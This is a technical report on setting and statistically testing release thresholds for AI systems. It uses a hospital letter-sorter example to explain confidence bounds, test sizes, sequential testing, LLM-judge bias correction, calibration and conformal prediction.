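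A later check raises the limit for the sorter. If a nurse rereads the routine pile and catches 60% of the sorter's misses, the other 40% go uncaught. If the final miss rate must stay at or below 2%, the sorter may miss up to 2% divided by 0.4, or 5%. In general, the sorter's limit is the final limit divided by one minus the catch rate.

| Share of misses the nurse catches | Sorter's own limit, for a final rate of 2% | Patients missed per year if the sorter misses 5% |
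|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 500 |
| 40% | 3.3% | 300 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 250 |
| 60% | 5.0% | 200 |
| 70% | 6.7% | 150 |

If the hospital sets the limit at 5% and the nurse catches only 40% of the sorter's misses, a sorter that just passes will leave 300 patients a year missed, the same as now. The hospital therefore needs to know how strong its evidence is for the 60% catch rate. If the nurse caught 30 misses out of 50 in a trial, the lower 95% confidence bound on the catch rate is about 47%, and using that bound lowers the limit to 3.8%.

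The formula is most sensitive to errors in the catch rate when that rate is high. At an estimated catch rate of 90%, the sorter could miss 20% of urgent letters, but if the true rate were 80%, twice as many patients would be missed as planned. The hospital must also measure the catch rate on letters that the sorter gets wrong, because a vague letter that misleads the sorter may also mislead the nurse. A catch should count only if the patient can still get an appointment within two weeks. The formula is useful for planning, but the hospital still needs to test the sorter and nurse together.

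The hospital can also weigh the losses from each kind of mistake to decide how sure it must be before it releases a system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines L as the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, those odds must be 1 to 100 or lower. A tester who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe then needs at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

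L is a guess, but changing it has a fairly small effect on the number of tests needed. Each clean test multiplies the odds by the same factor, so halving L to 50 reduces the number of tests by only about 15%, while making the harm rate ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests. An organisation should therefore put most of its effort into the harm rate, and check early on whether it could ever run enough tests for the limit it has in mind. The estimates of harm are also guesses, and the one in ten seriously harmed could be one in five. An advantage of this method is that someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong.

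### Asking experts and those affected

In February 2022, a Danish radiology department asked its staff what error rate they would accept from people reporting on arthritis of the knee, and then what rate they would accept from AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that 44 people accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. This is some evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard, but it is a poor basis for a limit. The staff disagreed widely about AI, and the standard deviation of their answers, 8.8 points, was larger than the average. The organisers also excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate for AI, an answer that would have raised the average to about 8.4%.

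The questions were also hard to answer well because they did not distinguish between missing arthritis and reporting it in a healthy knee, or mention what would happen to the patient. The poll included secretaries and administrative staff but no patients. The hospital could get more useful answers by asking a concrete question, such as whether respondents would accept a system that sends 200 urgent patients a year to the routine queue when staff now send 300.

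*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) develops this kind of questioning mathematically. Each party has its own minimum standard and only accepts or rejects what it is offered. The aim is to find an option everyone accepts, or prove there is none, with as few questions as possible. Everyone may accept a mixture even when no single option satisfies them all, for example sending 90% of cases to a high-performing but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one. The hospital would then have to explain to a patient why chance had decided which system read the letter. Requiring unanimity also gives everyone a veto, so one person who insists on no misses would leave the present 300 in place. The method is probably more useful for finding where people disagree than for making the final decision.

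### Who bears the errors and who sets the limit

Patients are harmed when the sorter misses a case, while the hospital saves staff time and the vendor gets paid. NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the playbook, says release decisions can take stakeholders' views into account but should "remain independent from stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests". *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023), a digest of the playbook's advice, notes that it also recommends involving affected communities and having a team independent of the developers assess the impacts. The hospital could give the decision to a panel of patients, family doctors and senior hospital doctors whose budgets do not depend on the sorter.

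The panel should know that a sorter can miss fewer patients in total than staff do and still miss some whom staff would have caught. Suppose that staff missed 30 of the 1,000 urgent test letters and the sorter missed 10, including 6 that staff also missed. The sorter would catch 24 patients whom staff had missed, but miss 4 whom staff had caught. Most people would accept that exchange. They might hesitate if all 4 needed an interpreter, so the hospital also needs a separate limit on gaps between groups.

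Some harms are difficult to compare. A draft that NIST announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (October 2026) would have organisations describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks. This helps with budgets but covers only the organisation's losses. A tumour that grows for three months would count financially only if the patient claimed compensation. The hospital does better to keep separate limits for separate harms, as it does with 2% for urgent letters and 10% for routine ones. It still has to weigh the harms against each other when it decides how strict each limit should be, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out. A rate makes little sense for a few kinds of error. The hospital might decide, for example, that a single letter filed under the wrong patient's name during testing will stop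 the release.

A limit can also be suspect because of when it was proposed. If a pilot gives a miss rate of 1.8% and the project team proposes a limit of 2% a week later, the panel should ask whether the team would have proposed the same limit after a result of 2.4%. Arguments based on the staff's 3% or the number of patients harmed would still hold after that result, but an argument that 2% is "achievable" would not. The performance of other systems is relevant, and the AI Act refers to the state of the art, but even the best available system may be too poor to use. The panel should examine the baseline just as closely, since a team could take the staff's error rate from their worst month. Opponents of a project can also manipulate the limit by demanding a rate that neither staff nor any system could reach.

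### Default thresholds

Published defaults have the advantage that whoever set them did not know how the hospital's system would perform. RISED, the framework for testing clinical AI, includes a full set. Bellibatlu and colleagues call them starting values, based on published conventions where these exist, and tell users to recalibrate them. The default for reliability is that fewer than 5% of decisions may change when testers make small changes to the input that should not matter, such as adding a little noise. The stated basis is that 5% is a common tolerance for decision errors in validating clinical prediction models, but the rate of errors is a different quantity from the rate of changed decisions. The same number is also used as the margin for dental crowns and, as 0.05, for AUROC in *Toward AI epidemiology*, which suggests that the choice is largely habit.

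Bellibatlu and colleagues checked how much their verdicts depended on the defaults, using a model for 10,000 simulated patients, 2,000 of them in the test set. In the table, "sensitivity" is RISED's term for the largest share of patients whose classification changes when the alert threshold moves away from 0.5.

| Measure | Result, with 95% interval | Default limit | Verdict at other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
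| Reliability | 6.4% (5.8% to 7.0%) | 5% | Fails from 2.5% to 5%, passes at 7.5% and 10% |
| Sensitivity | 19.9% (18.3% to 21.7%) | 10% | Fails from 5% to 15% |

Reliability is already measured precisely enough that more test cases would not settle whether the model passes. That depends on whether the limit is 5% or 7.5%, and the convention behind the default gives little reason to prefer either. The result also depends on which input changes are tested, since it is an average over four changes that altered between 2.5% and 10.1% of decisions. Without the most disruptive change, the average would be about 5.2%.

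A check that varies only the limit can make a verdict look more secure than it is. The verdict on sensitivity looks firmer because the model fails at every limit tried, but it depends on the range of alert thresholds tested. The test moved the alert threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and more than 10% of patients changed classification only at 0.25 and below or at 0.8 and above. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues call clinically realistic, the result would be within the limit.

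To do this check properly, the hospital writes down before the test which limits a reasonable person could defend, and why. For the letter sorter, the range might be 1.5% to 2.5%, because the staff's error rate is uncertain. After the test, the hospital finds where in that range the verdict changes. With 10 errors in 1,000 letters, the sorter passes at any limit above 1.7%, so the panel only needs to discuss whether anyone has a good reason for a lower limit. If someone does, the hospital can test more letters. If it found 20 errors in 2,000, the upper bound would be about 1.45%, and the sorter would pass at 1.5% too.

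The hospital should repeat the exercise for other choices it could reasonably have made differently, such as the nurse's catch rate or the definition of an urgent letter. It should still use the registered limit of 2% to decide the result.

### Numerical limits and structured judgement

Organisations that don't want to commit to a number often promise to keep risk "acceptable" or "appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI developers' safety policies, criticises one developer for this wording. The developer will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it should state that tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. Likewise, if the hospital releases a sorter that misses 4% of urgent letters, it has accepted that miss rate, whether or not anyone wrote it down. With a written number, testers can also work out how many letters they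 need, and outsiders can check the decision.

The alternative is a structured argument, often called a safety case, which sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use and what evidence supports each step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes statistical limits among that evidence, but warns that they are sensitive to biased data, to the design of the measure, and to assumptions such as independence between cases. In one of its examples, an organisation considers its system acceptable because the system's risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. A reader cannot tell from those numbers alone what would happen to anyone at that score. NIST (2023) also favours human judgement in choosing a threshold, because analysis can reveal a trade-off without resolving it.

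But a skilled writer can make a plausible case for almost any system, and a failed test is harder to explain away. For the letter sorter, the hospital should use both a measured limit and a written argument. The limit covers what the hospital can count. In the written argument, the hospital should explain why the limit is 2% and address what the test leaves out, such as whether staff will lose the skill they need to sort letters when the system is down. The hospital should hold back a sorter that fails the test, however good the argument, and can hold back one that meets the limit if the argument has a serious gap.

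Organisations have to rely more on judgement when there are few past events to count. This is the case with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, for which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls overall risk acceptance "underdeveloped". NIST suggests in *Map* that an organisation consider not going ahead if it finds even mapping a system's risks prohibitively difficult.

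## Comparing a confidence bound with the limit

The hospital has a limit of 2% and a stack of letters that senior doctors have judged urgent. It still needs a rule for turning a count of errors into a verdict. The sorter passes if every error rate compatible with the result is below the limit, and fails if every one is above it. If compatible rates lie on both sides of the limit, the result is inconclusive. The testers work through four steps:

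1. Count the errors, k, among the n urgent letters.
2. Calculate the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate. If it is below 2%, the sorter passes.
3. If it is not, calculate the lower 95% bound. If that is above 2%, the sorter fails.
4. In all other cases, record the result as inconclusive.

For a measure where higher is better, such as the share of cases caught, the lower bound must be above the limit. An inconclusive result keeps the sorter out of use for now, but it doesn't show that the sorter is bad.

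A simpler rule would compare the point estimate with the limit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) let developers of the most advanced models compare either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval with a threshold. They add that developers should test a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold. In a test of 1,000 letters, a sorter with a true error rate of 2.5% would pass on its point estimate about 13% of the time, by making fewer than 20 errors. It would pass on its upper bound about 0.3% of the time.

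### Calculating the bound

The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the exact bound for a proportion in 1934. Their upper bound is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. For k errors in n cases, it is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. In a spreadsheet, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the upper bound, and BETA.INV(0.05, k, n−k+1) gives the lower one.

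The sorter's ten errors in 1,000 letters give the upper bound of 1.7% used earlier, so the sorter passes. Five errors in 500 letters is also a 1% error rate, but the upper bound is 2.09%, so the result is inconclusive.

The hospital also has to specify whether the bound is one-sided. The formula puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is higher. With 12 errors in 1,000, the one-sided bound is 1.94% and the two-sided interval ends at 2.09%, so the system meets the limit only with the one-sided bound.

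If there are no errors, the formula can be solved by hand. The chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the system makes no errors in 300 letters, the bound is therefore about 1%. To get the bound under 2%, the hospital needs 149 letters without an error, and to get it under 0.1%, 2,995.

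Many tools use approximate bounds, which are usually close enough. *AgentAssay* uses one called the Wilson interval. In its worked example, an AI agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs, and its observed success rate is 90%. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs and a pass after 200. But the exact two-sided interval for 180 successes in 200 runs starts just below 85%, so the verdict under the exact method would still be inconclusive. A registered criterion should therefore also specify the formula for the bound.

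### How many cases to test

The rule keeps false releases rare whatever the size of the test. A sorter with a true error rate of exactly 2% would pass a test on 1,000 letters 3.8% of the time, and a worse sorter would pass less often. The size of the test mainly affects false holds. The chance that a good system passes, called the test's power, also depends on how far its true error rate is below the limit.

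| Urgent letters tested | Errors for a pass | Errors for an inconclusive result | Errors for a fail | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 12 | 13 to 28 | 29 or more | 79% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0 to 29 | 30 to 51 | 52 or more | 98% | 48% |

With 500 letters, a sorter that makes half as many errors as the limit allows would be held back more often than not. The test on 149 letters takes less work but would hold back such a sorter even more often, because it allows no errors. A sorter with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 22% of the time.

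These false holds lead to more missed patients. Across the eight hospitals, staff miss about 300 of 10,000 urgent letters a year, and a sorter with a true miss rate of 1% would miss 100, so each month without it means about 17 more missed patients. If an inconclusive result delays the sorter by three months, that is 50 patients. Multiplying 50 by the chance of a hold gives an expected increase of about 28 missed patients with a test on 500 urgent letters and about 10 with a test on 1,000. To find the extra 500 urgent letters, the doctors would have to read another 5,000 letters, which seems worthwhile unless the reading itself causes a long delay.

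The hospital could instead accept a higher or lower risk of false release. The usual standard for drugs in the United States is less than a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works, according to draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Under that standard, the sorter could make at most 11 errors in 1,000 letters instead of 12, and a sorter with a true error rate of 1% would pass 70% of the time instead of 79%.

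A team should do this arithmetic before it collects any letters, because the table may show that the planned test has little chance of passing even the system the team hopes it has built. If the system's true rate is near the limit, the team can't do much about this. A sorter with a true rate of 1.9% meets the limit, but the hospital would have to test about 120,000 urgent letters to give it an 80% chance of passing.

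### The rule applied to clinical models

Bellibatlu and colleagues built RISED, their framework for clinical AI, around the three-way verdict. A model has to pass eight tests, two for each of four properties: whether its decisions stay the same when the input changes slightly, whether it works equally well across patient groups, how much its decisions depend on the alert threshold, and practical matters such as speed. A fifth property, whether the scores track medical need, never blocks release, because the result depends on how need is measured.

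Several of these measures are not simple proportions, so the exact bound doesn't apply. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the bootstrap instead. They draw a random sample of patients from the test set, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculate the measure. They do this 1,000 times and take the interval from the spread of the results.

The simulated-patient model that failed on small input changes and on the alert threshold had an AUROC of 0.961. A high score was almost guaranteed, because the simulation generated the patients' outcomes from the same information that the model received, but many hospitals would take such a score as grounds for release. The result on a third property, the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups, was inconclusive. The gap was 0.059, and its interval, from 0.042 to 0.066, included the limit of 0.05.

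On five of the six sets of real data, the model failed the test of dependence on the alert threshold. On the sixth, from an American health survey, 9.8% of patients changed classification, against the limit of 10%. A rule based on the point estimate would have passed the model, but the interval ran from 7.8% to 11.6%, so the verdict was inconclusive. That test set had 820 people. A set of only 61 heart patients was enough for a fail, because 34.4% of them changed classification and the lower end of the interval, 22.8%, was still above the limit. A small test set can therefore be enough to detect a large failure, but it is rarely enough to pass a system that is close to the limit.

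### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people and could fully analyse 819, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

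The trial is a good example of a registered test in most respects. An outside company locked the software before the start and kept the results from the manufacturer, and the analysts fixed their plan before they received the final data. But readers can easily misread what the trial established, because each measure had two figures.

| Measure | Result, with 95% interval | Figure the lower bound had to exceed | Figure reported as the endpoint |
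|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease whom the system detected | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity: patients without it whom the system cleared | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls these figures "performance thresholds". In the statistical plan, however, they were alternative hypotheses, the performance levels that the trial was large enough to have a good chance of confirming. The data had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

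So the trial showed with confidence that IDx-DR detects more than 75% of cases, but with a lower bound of 81.8%, it did not show that the system detects more than 85%. To show that with the same detection rate, the trial would have needed roughly 900 patients with the disease, more than four times as many as it had. The specificity cleared both figures comfortably. None of this makes the authorisation wrong, since a limit of 75% may be reasonable where, as Abràmoff and colleagues note, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. But a buyer who read only the abstract could easily take 85% for the guaranteed minimum.

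A later device, the eye-screening system AEYE-DS, had a more clearly stated criterion. According to Innolitics, with one image per eye, its lower confidence bounds had to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The bounds it achieved were 83.3% and 88.2%.

Abràmoff and colleagues also checked whether missing answers could change their result. The reading centre that supplied the correct diagnoses had no completed grading for 40 participants, so the researchers ran a separate analysis that assumed the system had been wrong about every one of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which still exceeded 75%. The hospital could do the same with letters on which its senior doctors cannot agree. If the sorter passes even when all of those letters count as errors, it would pass however the disagreements were resolved.

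### Several criteria at once

The IDx-DR trial counted as a success only if both lower bounds cleared their limits. The letter sorter also has to meet two limits, one for urgent letters and one for routine ones. People who know some statistics often expect a correction here, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* gives the standard example from clinical trials, in which two independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 9.8% chance of producing at least one.

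That would matter if the hospital released the sorter for passing either test, but the sorter must pass both. If it breaks the limit for urgent letters, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing both. The risk of a false release stays at or below 5% however many criteria the hospital adds. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* calls the requirement to pass every test an "all-or-none" rule and confirms that each criterion can use the full 5% without adjustment.

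Requiring a system to pass several tests makes false holds more likely. If a good system has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both, the figure that *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives for drug trials. With eight such tests, the chance would be 17%. Larger tests can offset this. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials* calculates that a trial needing 64 people per group for one outcome needs 83 if it must succeed on two. The chance of passing every test falls less when a system that passes one test is more likely to pass the others.

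Adding the routine-letter criterion only slightly lowers the sorter's chance of passing. If the sorter really marks 7% of routine letters urgent, against a limit of 10%, it would pass that test on 1,000 routine letters about 96% of the time. It has a 79% chance of passing the test on urgent letters, so its chance of passing both is 76%. The hospital should still not add criteria that nobody would act on, since each one can hold back a good system.

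An unnecessary correction for multiple criteria makes the problem worse. If a hospital divided the 5% among eight criteria, the sorter could make at most 9 errors in 1,000 urgent letters. A sorter with a true error rate of 1% would then pass that one test 46% of the time instead of 79%, and patients would get no protection beyond what the all-must-pass rule already provides.

RISED applies the Holm correction to its eight tests to protect against wrongly declaring that a model has broken a limit. Each test produces a p-value, which is small when the data would be surprising if the model met the limit. The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 8, the next with 0.05 divided by 7, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. In the simulated data, only the two fails remained significant after the correction. Without it, a model exactly at all eight limits would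 have about a one in three chance of at least one false fail if the tests were independent. The correction is useful if a fail sends the developers on a long search for a cause. It does nothing to reduce false releases, so the phrase "corrected for multiple testing" on a RISED report does not mean that a pass is more trustworthy.

### Looking at the results early

Reading letters is slow, and the hospital will want to know how the test is going. Suppose the testers calculate the upper bound after every hundred letters and stop as soon as it falls below 2%. A sorter with a true rate of exactly 2% would then pass about 10% of the time by the thousandth letter, compared with 3.8% if they looked only at the end, because each look is another opportunity for the bound to fall below 2% by chance.

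Early looks are acceptable if the hospital plans them in advance and adjusts the confidence bound to allow for them. The simplest way is to divide the 5% risk of a wrong pass equally between the looks. With one look at 500 letters and another at 1,000, the hospital can use a 97.5% bound each time. The sorter passes if it has made at most 3 errors by the first look or at most 11 by the second. A sorter with a true error rate of 1% would pass at the first look about 26% of the time, which would spare the doctors half the reading.

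A fully sequential test allows a decision after every letter. It compares two hypotheses, such as a true rate of 1% and one of 2%, and keeps a running score of how much better one fits the results than the other. Testing stops when the score crosses a boundary fixed in advance. If the hospital allows a 5% chance of passing a sorter with a 2% rate and a 20% chance of stopping one with a 1% rate, the sorter can pass after 274 letters without an error, and each error adds about 69 letters to this requirement. The test would need about 610 letters on average if the true rate is 1%, and about 340 if it is 2%. A fixed test with similar risks needs about 1,000. If one letter in ten is urgent, the doctors would read nearly 4,000 fewer letters on average for a good sorter.

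*AgentAssay* recommends sequential tests because each run of an AI agent can cost several dollars. In its example, a fixed test of whether an agent still succeeds in 90% of runs takes 109 runs. The paper reports that the sequential test takes 52 on average if the agent is sound and 34 if its success rate has dropped to 80%. The second figure looks too low, since the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still about half as many runs as the fixed test. However, the sequential test gives weaker evidence of failure. When it stops against the sorter, the results fit a rate of 2% better than 1%, which is a good reason to hold the sorter back but does not prove that it breaks the limit.

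### Test cases that are not independent

The exact bound assumes that errors on different letters are independent, but real letters come in clusters. Suppose the 1,000 urgent letters come from 50 family practices, 20 from each, and each practice has its own template. If the sorter misreads one template, it will make several errors at once, and another sample of practices might have included three such templates or none.

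Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within it. With 20 letters per practice and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 letters carry about as much information as 513 independent ones. The ten errors count as about five in 513, which puts the upper bound slightly above 2%, so the sorter's pass becomes inconclusive.

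Under the FDA's conditions for software like IDx-DR, which Innolitics also reproduces, a manufacturer that uses several samples from one patient must not treat them as independent in its analysis without adequate justification. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by counting each patient once and using the worse of the two eyes. The letter sorter's criterion similarly counts only the first letter about a problem, but it doesn't account for shared templates. Repeated runs raise the same issue, because running a system ten times on each of 100 letters produces 1,000 results from only 100 letters.

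If the clusters are unavoidable, the testers can use the bootstrap and draw whole clusters (practices, in the hospital's case) instead of single cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. The study had 65,704 pairs of comments but only 82 papers, so each bootstrap sample drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and included all the relevant pairs from each.

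### Errors by automated graders

A language model can grade far more outputs than doctors can, and developers increasingly use one to decide which outputs count as errors. Its grading mistakes then affect the measured error rate. Suppose that the sorter also writes a short summary of each letter, and the hospital allows serious mistakes in at most 2% of summaries. A lenient grader that catches only half of the mistakes would turn a true rate of 3% into a measured 1.5%. With 10,000 summaries, the upper bound would be about 1.7%, and the summaries would pass. If a strict grader catches 90% of the mistakes but also flags 3% of the good summaries, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 3.9%, and the summaries would fail even though they meet the limit.

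Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. People grade a sample of the same outputs, which shows how often the grader is wrong in each direction. In the hospital's terms,

true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate).

For the strict grader this gives (3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), which is 1%. The correction removes the bias if the two rates are right, but it is very sensitive to errors in them. If the grader flags 3.5% of good summaries and the hospital believes it flags 3%, the corrected estimate is about 1.6% instead of the true 1%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty of both rates in the confidence interval, so grading a huge number of outputs by machine is not enough to make the interval narrow.

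*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a gate, but converts the limit rather than the measured rate. A limit of 2% on true mistakes becomes 3% + (90% − 3%) × 2%, or 4.74%, on flagged summaries. The method then lowers that figure to allow for chance in the machine-graded sample and in the two estimated rates. If doctors grade 1,000 summaries and the model another 10,000, the allowed share of flagged summaries falls to about 3.7%. A system with a true mistake rate of 1% would then pass roughly 40% of the time, compared with 79% if it were tested with the exact bound on the doctors' 1,000 grades alone.

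In this example, then, using the extra 10,000 grades is worse than leaving them out. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a grader helps. For a limit of 2%, a true failure rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, the grader would have to flag fewer than about 0.45% of good summaries. Graders help more when the limit is looser. In Feng and colleagues' own example, which has a limit of 25% and only 100 human grades, a good grader helps a lot. They warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, as they are at most strict gates.

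The human grades also have to come from the system under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a correction can amplify errors when the grader is weak and its error rates were measured on outputs that differ from those it is grading. A hospital that measured the grader on last year's sorter could therefore adjust this year's figures in the wrong direction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a related problem, because its grader wrongly matched 3.2% of dissimilar pairs. Whenever the measured share fell below 3.2%, the corrected figure would have been negative, so the researchers set it to zero. A grader with that error rate is of little use for a gate with a limit of 2%.

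### What a bound leaves out

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, the chance difference between the error rate in the test and the rate over all cases of the same kind, graded in the same way. It does not account for incorrect grading or for cases of a different kind from those tested.

IDx-DR illustrates both problems. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of such systems, it detected 91% of patients in a Dutch care programme whose diabetic retinopathy required referral when specialists graded the images by one standard, and 68% when they used another. A confidence interval around either figure would not have accounted for the change in standard. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to be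 lower in the trial, where clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs and the reference diagnoses came from wider, stereoscopic images that showed damage outside the system's view.

Unrepresentative cases are the greater danger for most gates, because a larger test makes the misleading result look more convincing. Suppose one urgent letter in ten is handwritten, the hospital's archive holds only typed letters, and the sorter gets 1% of typed letters and 15% of handwritten ones wrong. Its true error rate is 2.4%, which exceeds the limit, but it would probably pass a test on 1,000 archived letters. A test on 10,000, with 100 errors, would make the hospital more confident in the sorter by giving an upper bound of 1.2%, half the true error rate.

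## Using the system's own uncertainty as a release criterion

In the tests described so far, the sorter classifies every letter. The hospital could instead let it keep only the letters for which its predictions are fairly certain and refer the rest to staff. A sorter that misses 3% of all urgent letters might miss only 0.5% of the urgent letters it keeps, and could then be worth releasing. This works only if its predictions are least certain for the letters it would get wrong, so the hospital has to test that too.

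### Measuring uncertainty about a single case

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer. Developers often get a language model's confidence by asking it to state a number from 0 to 100.

A team can also train five versions of the sorter from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If they put the probability that a letter is urgent at 3%, 4%, 20%, 45% and 60%, the training data did not determine how to read that letter. This method requires extra computing, and five models trained on the same letters can all make the same mistake. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lists further measures, such as how far a prediction moves when testers make small random changes to the input.

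A developer can also train a model to give "undecided" as one of its answers. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model trained to answer yes, no or "TBD". The thresholds for acting on an answer stay outside the model in a recorded policy, so a reviewer can later check which one applied to a decision.

### Calibration

The sorter's probabilities need calibration just as the haemorrhage models' did: of the letters to which it gives a 20% probability of being urgent, about 20% should be urgent. To check this, testers group letters into bins by probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of letters that were urgent. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

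ECE = Σ (letters in bin ÷ all letters) × |average probability in bin − share urgent in bin|.

The test must reflect the mix of urgent and routine letters in real use. Half of the hospital's test letters are urgent, but only one in ten of the letters it receives is, so the testers have to give each routine letter nine times the weight of an urgent one.

A system's confidence can still be useful when it is poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a leading model estimate its chances of solving 87 open mathematical problems and then attempt them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, however, so the model usually gave higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve than to those it didn't. A referral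 threshold needs only a good ranking, because testers can find by experiment how high the stated confidence must be.

Good calibration does not make a system useful either. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital cases to care pathways. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.032, but it was right in just 35% of cases. Keeping only cases with confidence of at least 0.8 raised accuracy to 93% but left 97% of cases to people.

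A low ECE can also hide the most important errors. Suppose the sorter gives 800 of a month's 1,000 letters an average 0.1% probability of being urgent and marks them all routine. Those probabilities imply fewer than one urgent letter among the 800, but 0.5% of them, or four letters, are urgent. The sorter has then missed 4 of the month's 100 urgent letters, twice the limit, but the gap adds only 0.003 to the ECE. The hospital should therefore check the lowest-probability bins separately.

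A developer that uses a system's own uncertainty as a release criterion has to check calibration again for every new version. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 language models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertainty into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right one. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the testers take four steps:

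1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training, and choose α, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the right answer.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so that bad mistakes score high.
3. Put the scores in ascending order and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is q.
4. For a new case, include every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

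If the new case comes from the same source as the n earlier ones, then

1 − α ≤ P(the set includes the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof rests on a simple idea. The new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the others, so the chance that it is no higher than q is at least 1 − α. The model doesn't have to be good. A bad model also meets the guarantee, but with sets so large that they are of little use.

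The hospital mainly wants to avoid missing urgent letters, so it applies the method to 500 urgent letters with α = 2%. The position is 501 × 0.98, which rounds up to 491. Suppose the 491st score is 0.97, which means the sorter gave that letter a 3% probability of being urgent. Every new letter with at least a 3% probability of being urgent then has "urgent" in its set. The sorter may mark a letter routine only if that probability is below 3%. A letter whose set includes both answers goes to staff.

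The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 500 letters that the hospital might have drawn, so it doesn't prove that the sorter meets the 2% limit. With the set it did draw, the true miss rate has a 46% chance of being above 2% and a 5% chance of being above about 3.1%. Conformal prediction is a good way to choose a threshold, but the hospital still has to test that threshold on other letters and calculate a confidence bound.

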